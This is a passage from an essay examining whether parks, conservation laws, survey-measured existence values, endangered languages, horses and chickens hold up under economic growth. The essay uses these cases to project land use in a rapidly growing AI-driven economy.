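None of these studies involved AI, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI-driven economy. The elasticity formula suggests that AI would spare land in markets where people already have nearly as much as they want, and increase land use where demand keeps growing. Rice is a good candidate for sparing land, because people who already eat three full meals a day won't eat ten times as much when rice costs a tenth as much. Beef is less likely to spare land, at least while many people who would like to eat it every day can't afford to.

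Even for rice, the elasticity might not stay low. If grain became cheap enough, companies might turn it into fuel or plastic, and there is no obvious limit to how much fuel or plastic an economy could use. A tenfold increase in yields would push prices far below the range in which anyone has measured demand.

An AI boom would also raise incomes, at least for some people, and the formula leaves this out. If demand for food rises by m% for each 1% increase in income, and incomes grow by g%, farmland changes by roughly (e − 1)x + mg. Suppose yields rise by 20%, e is 0.3 and m is 0.5. Higher yields alone would reduce farmland by 14%, but a 30% rise in incomes would add 15%, leaving slightly more farmland than before. If people already had plenty to eat and m were 0.1, farmland would instead shrink by 11%. For Mexico's families, m was probably closer to 0.5, since they spent part of their new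 income on beef and milk.

The Brazilian farmers who gave up pasture did so partly because they couldn't afford to expand everything. If AI made capital abundant, farmers could plant more crops without giving up pasture. Food is also only one use of land. Demand for computing has so far shown little sign of levelling off, so more efficient computing may use more land and energy overall, much as better steam engines increased the demand for coal.

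## Evaluations of parks and laws: whether explicit protection holds

Neither higher incomes nor higher yields reliably keep forests standing, so people who want to keep a forest often ask the government to ban clearing it. The best-known form of explicit protection is the national park. Typically the state owns the land and bans farming, logging and mining, though it may build roads and hotels for visitors. The stricter US Wilderness Act of 1964 lets Congress set aside federal land where, with some exceptions, nobody may build a road, drive a vehicle or run a business.

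Species laws protect whatever places a rare plant or animal needs. Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, federal agencies may not build or license anything that would jeopardise the survival of a listed species. Under a conservation easement, a landowner sells or donates the right to develop the land, often for a tax deduction, and the restriction binds every later owner. Indigenous title gives a people legal ownership of territory they have long used. It doesn't forbid clearing, but it can help the owners keep loggers out. Territories of Indigenous peoples and local communities cover at least 13.6% of the world's land, according to Mongabay's *Glimmers of promise for 30x30 goal* (2024), though governments don't recognise all their claims.

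In 2022 nearly 200 countries agreed to conserve 30% of the world's land and water by 2030. By August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of land and inland waters, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Including places that conserve nature under other arrangements brings the total to 18.45%. Governments would have to add an area nearly the size of Russia in about four years to reach 30%. More than 50 countries and territories already report reaching 30% on land, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). But existing commitments would bring the world to only about 27% by 2030, according to Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026).

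Better counting may close some of the gap. *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (Cornwall, 2026) describes research that found millions of acres of overlooked conservation land, including sacred sites and watersheds, though often not in the places that most need protecting. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) quotes the target as requiring land to be "effectively conserved and managed", and coverage figures alone can't show whether that is happening.

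### Land that nobody wanted

Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, divided 147 countries into squares one kilometre across and tested which features predicted whether a square was protected. Steeper land was more likely to be protected in 107 countries and less likely in 25. Land farther from roads was more likely to be protected in 108 countries and less likely in 26. The strictest parks were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the others. A strict park can therefore look effective simply because few people want to farm there.

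Politics helps explain the pattern. A park on good land takes a lot from a few loggers, miners and farmers, who lobby against it, while everyone else benefits only a little. Beacham, in *Conserving What's Left*, finds that regions attractive to extractive industries get less protection, while countries with more environmental groups and more environmental treaties protect a wider range of ecosystems. Governments also consider whose voters will lose out. Mangonnet, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) found in *Playing Politics with Environmental Protection* that the government created more protected areas in Brazilian Amazon municipalities run by opposition mayors than in those run by its allies.

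A fair test has to estimate how much forest a park would have lost without protection. One method, matching, compares the park with unprotected forest on equally steep and remote land. Suppose a park loses 2% of its forest in a decade, while matched unprotected forest loses 5% and unprotected forest across the country loses 20%. The park saved 3% of its forest, not the 18% that the national comparison would suggest.

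### Costa Rica

In an influential 2008 study, Kwaw Andam, Paul Ferraro and colleagues examined parcels of Costa Rican land that had forest in 1960, recording which ones the government later protected and which had lost their forest by 1997. They then matched the protected parcels with unprotected ones that were similar in suitability for farming and distance from roads, cities and the forest edge.

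The matched comparison implied that about 10% of the protected forest would have been lost without protection. Conventional comparisons, which ignored these differences, overestimated how much forest protection had saved by more than 65%. The team also checked whether people had cleared nearby forest instead, and found this effect negligible.

So the parks did save forest, but most of the forest inside them would have survived anyway, at least until 1997, mainly because clearing it wasn't worthwhile. Comparing the unbroken forest inside the boundary with the pasture outside would greatly overstate the law's effect.

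Matching can only account for differences that researchers measure. If officials protected places where local people already disliked logging, the forest might have survived because of that dislike, and matching on slope and roads wouldn't reveal it. Andam and colleagues tested how sensitive their result was to such hidden differences and judged that it held up.

### What parks save elsewhere

Joppa and Pfaff (2010) applied matching to 147 countries and found that protection reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of them. Matching lowered the estimated benefit in about 80% of the countries, according to a summary in *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*.

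In *National parks and other protected areas often fail to conserve Earth's forests*, Neal compares forest loss just inside and just outside the boundaries of protected areas. Land on the two sides is usually similar, so a sudden difference in forest loss at the boundary is probably due to the protection. Using satellite data for 2001 to 2022 and the boundaries of about 300,000 protected areas, Neal estimates that protection prevents 30% of the forest loss that would otherwise occur. Protection was highly effective in New Zealand, Canada and Scandinavia, but almost completely ineffective in Indonesia, Bolivia, Madagascar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

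Other estimates look much smaller. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* reports effects of about 2% in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2008, and about 1% in Costa Rica between 2000 and 2005. These figures look smaller partly because they are best read as shares of the forest, whereas Neal's is a share of the loss. If a forest would lose 5% of its area without protection and loses 3.5% with it, protection has saved 1.5% of the forest and prevented 30% of the loss.

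Comparing forest loss on either side of a park's boundary can also exaggerate the park's effect. Suppose that people would clear 10 hectares on each side without the park, and that the park shifts 3 hectares of clearing from inside to outside. They now clear 7 hectares inside and 13 outside. The park seems to have prevented 46% of the loss, although the total is still 20 hectares. Such displacement sometimes happens. *The Deforestation Menace* concludes that protected territories shield their own forests but deflect clearing to unprotected land, contrary to what Andam and colleagues found in Costa Rica.

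Protection seems to work better against some threats than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss*, studied more than 160,000 protected areas and found them 33% more effective than unprotected land at reducing habitat loss. Most slowed the spread of buildings after their creation, but they were much worse at stopping farms and deforestation. This is mildly encouraging for an economy whose new demand for land comes from data centres and factories, since data centres are easy to spot and officials know whom to fine. But built-up land grew by 4.34% a year inside protected areas between 1972 and 2019, compared with 3.40% outside. This difference is less worrying than it sounds, because built-up land inside protected areas started from almost nothing and covered only 0.18% of their area in 2019.

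Forest cover is also an incomplete measure, because hunters can kill off a forest's animals without felling a tree. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* provides some direct evidence on mammals. It reports that places protected since the 1970s lost an average of 10.3% of their mammal species, compared with 15.8% in places protected later and 20.7% in places never protected.

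The kind of protection matters too. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* used matching to compare several kinds in the Peruvian Amazon between 2005 and 2021. Parks and other protected areas prevented about half of the deforestation that would otherwise have happened, and Indigenous lands prevented 20%. Areas where the government had granted mining rights lost 24% more forest than expected. Indigenous lands may have prevented less because their owners are entitled to use the forest, and many need to.

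A review by van Benthem (2023) concludes that protection has usually had at most a modest effect on forest cover, with stronger effects where development pressure is high. In the Brazilian Amazon, for instance, protected areas near cities and roads saved more forest than remote ones. If AI raised demand for land, parks that now make little difference might start to prevent clearing, but governments would also have more reason to abolish them.

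### Hetch Hetchy

*Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement* (Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019) lists the ways Congress loosened Yosemite National Park's protection after creating the park in 1890. Congress allowed wagon roads in 1892, and power lines, dams and pipes in 1901. In 1905 and 1906 it removed 1,309 square kilometres from the park, about a third of the original area, which opened that land to logging and mining.

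The fight over damming the Hetch Hetchy valley for San Francisco's water followed these losses. John Muir compared the plan to using cathedrals as water tanks. He and his allies also praised the valley as a place for recreation. According to Banzhaf, the historian Roderick Nash considers this a mistake. Supporters of the dam could reply that a reservoir would offer boating and fishing. Gifford Pinchot considered love of the valley a private feeling that should play no part in public decisions. He told Congress that conservation meant putting every piece of land to the use "in which it will serve the most people".

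Congress approved the dam in 1913, so the valley's protection lasted 23 years. The valley is still under water. In 2012 San Francisco's voters rejected a proposal to plan for draining it, though the city was far richer than in 1913 and Muir's Sierra Club was famous. Draining it would have meant replacing a water supply the city had relied on for generations.

Some of the other losses were easier to reverse. Qin and colleagues report that more than half of the land Congress cut from the park later became wilderness areas. Roads have broken up the forests in these areas less than forests that never regained protection. Part of that difference may predate the renewed protection, however, because Congress usually looks for land with few roads when it designates wilderness.

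The defeat also helped later campaigns. In the 1950s conservationists cited Hetch Hetchy when they opposed a dam at Echo Park, inside Dinosaur National Monument. Congress dropped that dam in 1956, but the law it passed authorised another at Glen Canyon, which was not protected as a park or monument.

### How often governments take protection back

*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) compiles records of governments weakening, shrinking or abolishing protected areas. It covers 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments loosened the rules in 2,705 cases, reduced the area in 698, and abolished the protected area in 346. These decisions removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. More than three quarters of the cases date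 from 2000 or later, partly because there were more protected areas to change by then.

Among cases with a known cause, 62% involved industrial-scale development, such as dams, roads, mines, oil wells and plantations. Another 28% involved local demand for land or claims to it. Some of these changes did no obvious harm to nature. For example, most of the 269 US cases came from a single 2016 rule that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks if the ecological effect was not significant.

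The cases affected 3,048 protected areas out of more than 200,000 worldwide, or about 1.5%. Governments withdrew protection from less than 3% of the area they had protected. But the true shares are higher, because nobody has searched the legal archives of most countries. Where researchers searched them systematically, they found changes in 12% of state-designated protected areas in Amazonia, 20% of those on land in Australia and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

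Protection seems weakest where it is most needed. In the tropics, governments were more likely to reduce protected areas that were large and close to population centres. In Brazil, they were more likely to shrink or abolish protected areas that had already lost a lot of forest. This gives illegal loggers an incentive to clear trees and then ask for a boundary change.

A single decision can also affect many places at once, and such decisions accounted for 89% of the cases. In 2015, for example, the Congolese parliament passed a law that allowed oil exploration to be authorised in every protected area in the country. This is a particular danger if an AI boom creates sudden national demand for copper or power, because a legislature can pass one exemption for many places instead of facing a separate dispute over each.

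Governments later reversed 24% of the reductions in protection worldwide and 67% of those in Amazonia. Golden Kroner and colleagues note that removing protection sped up forest loss in Peru and peninsular Malaysia. Reversal works best before the forest is cleared, because restoring legal protection can't bring back old forest.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Legal protection can last for decades under pressure and still fail, as it did in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Congress approved oil and gas development there in 2017, after 114 failed proposals over 30 years. Supporters of drilling had to win only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 115 attempts would be 69%.

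But an auction of drilling rights in the refuge attracted no bids in January 2025, so for a time poor prospects of profit protected the refuge more than the law did. In July 2025 Congress ordered at least four more auctions within ten years.

The Trump administration loosened other protections in 2025, often to increase supplies of energy, timber or minerals. In June it announced that it would rescind the Roadless Rule, which since 2001 had restricted road building and logging on nearly 59 million acres of national forest. In October the president approved a 211-mile road, partly through Gates of the Arctic National Preserve, to a copper-rich district in Alaska. The 1980 law that created the preserve made an exception for such a road by guaranteeing it a route.

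These decisions have begun to involve data centres too. An executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed agencies to offer federal land for data centres and to speed up environmental reviews. It also called for a single consultation under the Endangered Species Act to cover ten years of common construction work. The order reduced the scrutiny each project might receive, though it left park boundaries unchanged.

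Other governments added protection. Madagascar created 21 new protected areas covering 1.82 million hectares in February 2026, according to HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments. Neal found that the country's existing protected areas did almost nothing to prevent forest loss, so the new ones may not work either. In January 2026, a high seas treaty came into force that will let countries create protected areas in international waters. Protected and conserved areas cover only 1.66% of those waters, according to IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature.

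### Whether a law can outlast the wish behind it

People who care about a place usually have to persuade a legislature to protect it, so protection depends at first on people's preferences. A law whose supporters have lost power is a more interesting case.

*Politics driving efforts to reduce biodiversity conservation in the United States* (Le Velly, Delacote and colleagues, 2024) followed federal protected areas from 2001 to 2018. When a district's seat in the House of Representatives changed from a Democrat to a Republican, the yearly chance that somebody would propose or enact a reduction in protection there rose by about 2.6 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance was 3.1%. Elections affected proposals more than they affected enacted changes.

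Le Velly and colleagues count 677 proposals to reduce protection for infrastructure, mining, oil or gas, of which only seven were enacted. The ratio makes the laws look stronger than they are, because one bill can count many times. Proposals in 2011 and 2015 to allow security infrastructure near the borders, for example, would each have affected 191 protected areas. The counts also don't reflect the size of each reduction. In 2017, President Trump cut the Bears Ears monument in Utah by 85% with one proclamation. Even so, many protections survived years when their opponents held a majority.

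A law can prolong a preference because repeal takes effort and attention. A legislature that would not create a park today may still leave an old one alone, especially if a few voters love it and most don't care. The law can sometimes strengthen the preference too, because visitors, guides and nearby hotels come to have a stake in keeping the park.

But a determined majority can usually override explicit protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped an almost finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress exempted it in a 1979 spending bill.

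Public opposition can also protect land when the law doesn't. In June 2025 Senator Mike Lee of Utah proposed selling millions of acres of federal land, and withdrew the plan after hunters and members of his own party objected. Ecuador's government authorised oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park in 2013, and voters chose to end the drilling in a 2023 referendum.

### Which protections are hardest to undo

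The legal steps needed to remove protection vary a great deal, even within one country.

| Protection in the United States | How a government can end it |
|---|---|
| Agency rule, such as the Roadless Rule | The agency issues a new rule, usually after public comment |
| National monument created by a president | A later president issues a proclamation, though its legality is disputed |
| National park or wilderness area | Congress passes a law |
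| Species protection that blocks a project | A committee grants an exemption, or Congress passes a law |
| Conservation easement | A court ends it, or the government takes the land and pays compensation |
| New York's Forest Preserve | Two successive state legislatures and then the voters amend the constitution |

Bears Ears National Monument shows the weakness of a protection that one person can create. President Obama proclaimed it in 2016, President Trump shrank it in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. In 2025 the Justice Department issued an opinion that presidents may abolish monuments.

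New York's constitution has required the state to keep its Forest Preserve "forever wild" since the 1890s. Voters can make exceptions, and in November 2025 they approved one for an Olympic sports complex in the Adirondack mountains, on condition that the state add 2,500 acres of forest to the preserve. An amendment takes years and needs voters' approval, so opponents have time to bargain for something in return. By contrast, Golden Kroner and colleagues found that only 5% of reductions in protection worldwide came with new protection elsewhere.

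People may still ignore a protection that is hard to repeal. Congo could write its parks into its constitution, but that wouldn't pay for rangers. An easement also needs somebody to inspect the land and take violators to court. Making a rule harder to change can even weaken its enforcement, because people who can't change it may find it cheaper to bribe the inspector.

### Protection under much faster growth

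None of these studies covers an economy growing at close to 30% a year. Between one US presidential election and the next, the world economy grows by about 9% at the historical rate, but it would nearly triple at 30%. A law designed to survive one hostile administration would have to withstand a much larger increase in the value of the land it protects over those four years.

New protections would also have less time to take effect. Li and colleagues found that protected areas took one to six years to start slowing habitat loss persistently. An economy growing 30% a year reaches almost five times its original size in six years.

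The average effects that researchers have measured may not carry over either. Even if they do, parks could lose much more forest when demand for land rises. Suppose a park would lose 5% of its forest in a decade without protection, and the law prevents 30% of that loss, so the park loses 3.5%. If demand for land rose so much that the park would otherwise lose 40%, and the law still prevented 30% of the loss, the park would lose 28%, even though the law would save eight times as much forest as before. Nobody has ever made a serious offer for the land in many steep, remote parks, so their survival is weak evidence of how they would fare if demand rose.

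However, growth could improve enforcement. Neal blames weak protection in many developing countries partly on corruption, political instability and lack of money, and suggests real-time satellite alerts as one remedy. Richer governments could pay more rangers, and AI systems could check every new satellite image for illegal clearing. This would help where a government wants to enforce its laws but can't, though not where the government itself wants the land, as San Francisco's supporters in Congress wanted Hetch Hetchy.

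As land becomes more valuable, the people who would gain from removing its protection can afford to spend more on trying, as in the formal models of limits on an optimizer. This favours protecting land early. Governments have found it easiest to protect places that nobody yet wants, which does little to save forest this decade but could be a good way to prepare for a boom. The same reasoning applies to proposals to leave most of the solar system undeveloped, since no mining company yet has a business there to defend.

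## Preferences without legal protection: surveys, languages and animals

Laws that protect forests last longer when people want the forests kept, so it matters how many people care about things they will never use, and how much they would give up for them. Market prices don't show this existence value, so economists try to measure it with contingent valuation, which uses surveys that describe a change and ask whether people would pay a certain amount for it. Billions of dollars came to depend on the method after two American oil spills, because polluters could owe compensation for harm to places that most of the public never visits.

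### Two oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey for the State of Alaska that took its researchers 18 months to design. Interviewers visited randomly chosen homes across the country and spoke to 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each. They explained that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but no species faced extinction and bird numbers should recover within three to five years. They showed no pictures of oiled birds, to avoid stirring up emotion.

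The interviewers then described a plan for Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the sound for ten years, which would prevent another such spill. Each household would pay a one-time tax, and the researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four amounts to vote on. Support for the plan was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

From these votes and a follow-up question at a second price, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion, a cautious figure because a few people would pay far more than the median. The lowest average consistent with the votes was $53.60, which gives $4.87 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on cleanup and restoration.

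The total includes more than existence value. About a third of respondents thought they were at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska, and they tended to be willing to pay more. Most respondents would pay something, but few would pay much. About 29% wouldn't pay even $5, some because they thought Exxon should pay, and only 17 people agreed to give up more than 1% of their income.

In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A team working for the US government interviewed 3,656 people and asked them to vote on a one-time tax of between $15 and $435 to prevent similar damage. The team estimated that households were willing to pay at least $153 on average, or $17.2 billion in total. This figure includes use value as well as existence value, because the damage described to respondents included lost recreation trips. BP's 2016 settlement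 included $8.8 billion for natural resources, but the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced the amount.

### Paying the same for more

If people value birds, they should pay more to save 200,000 of them than to save 2,000. Researchers funded by Exxon tested this by asking three groups what they would pay to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was about $80 in the group told that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 in the group told 20,000 and $88 in the group told 200,000.

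The economist Jerry Hausman thinks this kind of result discredits such surveys. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), he argues that respondents often have no settled preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". They may be offering to pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, in which case the number of birds hardly matters.

Defenders reply that the bird survey was a poor test. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway. Respondents who noticed the percentages could reasonably treat the three cases as nearly the same. The Deepwater Horizon team tested more carefully whether people would pay more to prevent more harm. It told half its respondents about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost trips, and told the rest about harm to dolphins,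 deep-water corals and young sea turtles as well. Support was higher for the longer list at every price, and the estimated average people would pay rose from $136 to $153.

That rules out complete indifference to the amount of damage. But a 12.5% increase is hard to judge, because nobody knows how much worse the longer list should seem. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach*, another defence, argues that many results that once seemed to violate economic theory are consistent with it, and that others also appear when people spend real money.

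Economists measure the response with a scope elasticity, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the amount protected rises by one percent. In the bird survey it was about 0.02. A 2017 book that BP funded suggested 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for a plausible answer. In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Whitehead (2024) objects that economic theory justifies neither threshold, and that the elasticity could fall anywhere between zero and one. He also criticises the book's data quality. One of its studies estimated willingness to pay at $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. The survey it was meant to replicate had found $279, with an interval from $245 to $328.

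Researchers on both sides had clients, and Whitehead discloses that he worked for Florida on its case against BP. But he concedes one of the book's main complaints, that some respondents say yes at almost any price. In his own survey, he estimated a 36% chance that a respondent was ignoring the cost, and correcting for this halved the estimate of willingness to pay.

The surveys are therefore good evidence that many people would pay something to protect places they don't use, but only weak evidence of how much they want protected. If the scope elasticity is 0.2, people would pay only 37% less to protect the last 10% of a forest than to protect all of it. A planner who trusted the surveys might keep a small part of each place and clear the rest.

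In *How Much Is God Worth?*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that love of wilderness is a religious commitment, so pricing it makes no sense. It adds that people who believe in economic progress may dislike seeing land left idle, so a wilderness would have negative existence value for them. Economists could in principle subtract what these people would pay to have the land developed. But the objection is partly fair, because surveys usually ask about harm to nature and seldom about regret at leaving it alone.

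### Whether willingness to pay keeps up with income

Richer people say they would pay more for nature, but the amount may have to rise as fast as income to keep pace with land rents. Jacobsen and Hanley's 2009 paper, *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, combined 145 estimates from 46 surveys on six continents. Its main estimate of the income elasticity was 0.38, so someone whose income doubled would pay about 30% more.

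Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, analysed 735 estimates from 396 surveys in 74 countries. These covered services such as clean air and flood control as well as wildlife. Their central estimate is 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72, so a doubling of income adds about 50%. The answer depends on the statistical model, and with few control variables it falls back to 0.38. It also varies with the subject and the place:

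| Surveys included | Income elasticity of willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| All | 0.59 |
| Biodiversity | 0.77 |
| Forests | 0.66 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 |
| Europe | 0.82 |
| Asia | 0.28 |
| Richest quarter of samples | 1.91 |

The estimate in the last row is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 0.85 to almost 3. If it is right, rich people's willingness to pay grows nearly twice as fast as their income, which would change the outlook for an AI boom. But when Drupp and colleagues split the samples at the median income, the two halves had almost the same elasticity, 0.68 and 0.71.

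These surveys also compare people in different countries rather than following the same people as they get richer. If respondents take the prices in a questionnaire as a hint about what is reasonable, rich and poor people will give answers that are too similar, making the elasticity look too low. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say there is no clear test of it.

An experiment with about 1,500 Germans points the other way. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2026), in *Complementarity Preferences*, had each person divide a budget between themselves and tree planting by the state forestry service 30 times, at varying planting prices. Most people spent a larger share on trees when planting became more expensive, which suggests they didn't see money as a good replacement for trees. In the standard model, this behaviour implies a median income elasticity of about 2.5. The results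 were similar whether the money was real or imaginary.

That is far from 0.59, and the experiment is probably the less reliable guide to what people do as they grow rich. Participants were dividing a small windfall, so nobody's income changed by much. In the fitted model, the typical person gave trees slightly more weight than their own money, which hardly anyone does with a salary. Someone who just likes to split things evenly between two recipients could also appear to consider trees irreplaceable.

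Drupp and colleagues also prove a theoretical result that may matter more, which is that differences in how people's willingness to pay responds to income generally raise the average. Suppose that everyone would pay $100 today, and that half the population has an income elasticity of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. If incomes rise a hundredfold, the first half would pay $1,000 each and the second $100,000, an average of $50,500. If everyone had an elasticity of 1, the average would be only $10,000. So as an economy grows, a devoted minority can come to account for nearly all of a forest's value, provided that the minority shares in the growth.

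The elasticity is probably below one for the average person at today's incomes, but it is unknown for people many times richer. If it stayed at 0.59 while output and rents rose 190-fold, as they would over twenty years of 30% annual growth, willingness to pay would rise about 22-fold. A forest would then be worth keeping at the end only if people valued it at nearly nine times its rent at the start.

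### The species people pay for

Conservation money goes to a small and unrepresentative group of species. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard et al., 2025) examined about 14,600 projects worth nearly $2 billion over 25 years. Vertebrates received 83% of the money. Plants and invertebrates, which make up most known species, received 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%. Only about 6% of threatened species got any support, while 29% of the money went to species that weren't threatened.

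Government spending is just as lopsided. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the United States spends about $1.2 billion a year on threatened and endangered species, roughly half of it on salmon and steelhead trout. In 2020 the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100. The snail is on the same legal list as the salmon, but listing doesn't guarantee funding.

People catch and eat salmon, so spending on them doesn't always reflect existence value. Bees, too, are popular partly because they are useful. The Latecomer points out that people make great efforts to protect bees, which pollinate crops, while treating wasps as pests even though wasps also pollinate. Protecting popular animals can protect others by accident, since a forest kept for tigers also shelters its beetles. A snail that lives where no popular animal does gets no such help. Some writers doubt that AI systems would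 favour the same animals, or any at all.

### Languages

Few laws dictate what language parents speak to their children at home, so languages can show what people keep when the choice is largely theirs. Amano and colleagues (2014), in *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk*, applied the criteria that biologists use for endangered species and found that 25% of the world's languages were threatened. Recent declines in the number of speakers were mainly at high latitudes and were strongly linked to economic growth. Many of the smallest languages are in the tropics and the Himalayas, where much of the growth is still to come.

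Languages don't seem to follow the same pattern as forests, which many countries stopped clearing once they were rich. This is probably because growth makes widely spoken languages more useful. A parent who speaks only the local language to a child may make it harder for the child to get a job in the city. The parent bears that loss, while everyone who values linguistic diversity shares the benefit.

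Bromham and colleagues (2022) partly disagree about the cause. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, they tested 51 predictors across 6,511 languages. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and more years of schooling, but income was not among the five predictors that held up consistently. Since roads and schools usually come with economic growth, both studies may reflect the same process. Bromham and colleagues expect the rate of language loss to triple within 40 years unless people intervene.

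Governments in the United States, Canada and Australia sent Indigenous children to schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Part of the link between wealth and language loss therefore reflects coercion by rich states rather than choices minorities made once they had money.

A determined group can reverse a language's decline, as happened with Hawaiian. By the early 1980s, fewer than 50 children spoke it. In 1984, families and teachers opened a preschool taught entirely in Hawaiian, two years before the state lifted its restrictions on teaching in the language. Families supported the effort with fees and volunteer work before public money came. A 2016 state report counted about 18,600 people who spoke Hawaiian at home.

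Wales has spent far more, and has Welsh-language schools, a television channel and laws requiring public bodies to use the language. Even so, the 2021 census counted 538,000 speakers, down from 562,000 in 2011. Rich societies can keep a language in use, but each new generation has to learn it.

People have settled for recording many languages. Since 2002 a programme funded by the charity Arcadia has paid linguists to document endangered languages around the world. An archive costs little and lets a community try to revive its language later, but it doesn't keep the language in everyday use. AI could make recording and transcription almost free, which might make it easier to accept an archive as enough.

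### Horses

Around 1920 the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Farms had about 250,000 tractors then. By 1960 they had 4.7 million, and only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Farmers stopped breeding replacements and sold many of the animals for slaughter, some to make dog food.

Average incomes roughly doubled over those forty years, and Americans were surely fond of horses, but the number of horses still fell by nearly 90%. A farmer who replaced a team with a tractor no longer had to pay to feed the horses all winter. Heavy working breeds declined most. In 1954 the American registry for Percherons, once the country's most popular draft horse, recorded only 85 new animals.

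Then the number of horses rose again, because people wanted to ride. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2005, including 3.9 million kept for recreation and 2.7 million for shows. Its methods differ from those of the old farm counts, but the rise is too large for that difference to explain. The council's estimate then fell to 7.2 million in 2017 and about 6.7 million in 2023.

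The law had little to do with the horse's recovery. Congress protected wild horses and burros in 1971, but only about 73,000 lived on federal rangeland in 2025, roughly one for every ninety horses in the council's estimate. Private owners paid for nearly all the others. They mostly kept light riding horses rather than the kinds that had pulled ploughs, and they kept them for pleasure, which is still a use. The recovery therefore shows that growing wealth can create a new use for something that has lost its old one, but not that Americans would pay to keep millions of horses that nobody rode.

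### Chickens

Chickens have remained useful to people, who now slaughter more than 70 billion a year, and they are among the most numerous birds that have ever lived. Breeding them for meat has changed their bodies. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared three strains of meat chicken raised side by side on the same feed. At 56 days, the birds weighed an average of 0.9 kilograms for the 1957 strain, 1.8 for the 1978 strain and 4.2 for the 2005 strain.

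Breeders achieved this by selecting the birds that grew fastest on the least feed, and for a long time they gave little weight to whether the birds could walk. In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 British birds at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly, and 3.3% could hardly walk. We would expect this from optimization theory, since breeders left leg health out of the objective. Leg health does have a lower limit, though, because a bird that can't reach its feed doesn't grow.

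Welfare laws came decades after the new farming methods. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban bare cages for laying hens from 2012, and in 2007 it limited how tightly farmers could pack meat chickens. Neither law restricted how fast the birds grew. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply the federal humane slaughter law to poultry, and the main changes came from state ballots. In 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters supported a measure to ban the sale of eggs from tightly confined hens, when only about one in ten American hens lived outside a cage.

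Shoppers could already buy cage-free eggs, but most didn't. Some voters may not have thought about the price, but a person can also sensibly refuse to pay extra alone, when one shopper makes almost no difference, and still vote for a rule that makes everybody pay. The oil-spill surveys asked for votes on a tax for much the same reason. Purchases can therefore understate how much people care about hens or forests, and the preference may have little effect until there is a vote on it.

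### What the survivors had in common

| Case | What people kept | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened species | Mostly birds and mammals; about 6% of threatened species got project money | Governments and donors |
| Small languages | A few revived languages, and recordings of many others | Families, governments and charities |
| American horses | About 3 million at the low point, later 9.2 million, mostly for riding | Farmers, then riders |
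| Farmed chickens | Tens of billions, with greatly altered bodies | People who buy meat and eggs |

Animals were numerous when people used them, whether for meat or for riding, and people bred them to suit that use. If people valued a forest only for its carbon, they might similarly replace it with plantations of fast-growing trees bred to store more carbon.

Things with little practical use were more likely to survive if a small group could maintain them without anyone else's cooperation. One enthusiast can keep a horse on a few acres, but a language needs a community that uses it every day. A single rich owner can preserve a large forest, but has to turn down the rent every year and find an heir who will do the same.

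Horse numbers also fell slowly, over forty years, so enough animals were left to breed from when people wanted them for pleasure. In a much faster-growing economy, people might take up riding for pleasure sooner, but machines could also replace horses sooner. Horses commonly live for 25 years or more, so owners who no longer needed theirs would have to decide within a few years whether to keep feeding them or send them to slaughter.

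## Projections of an AI economy: its land, its energy and who directs it

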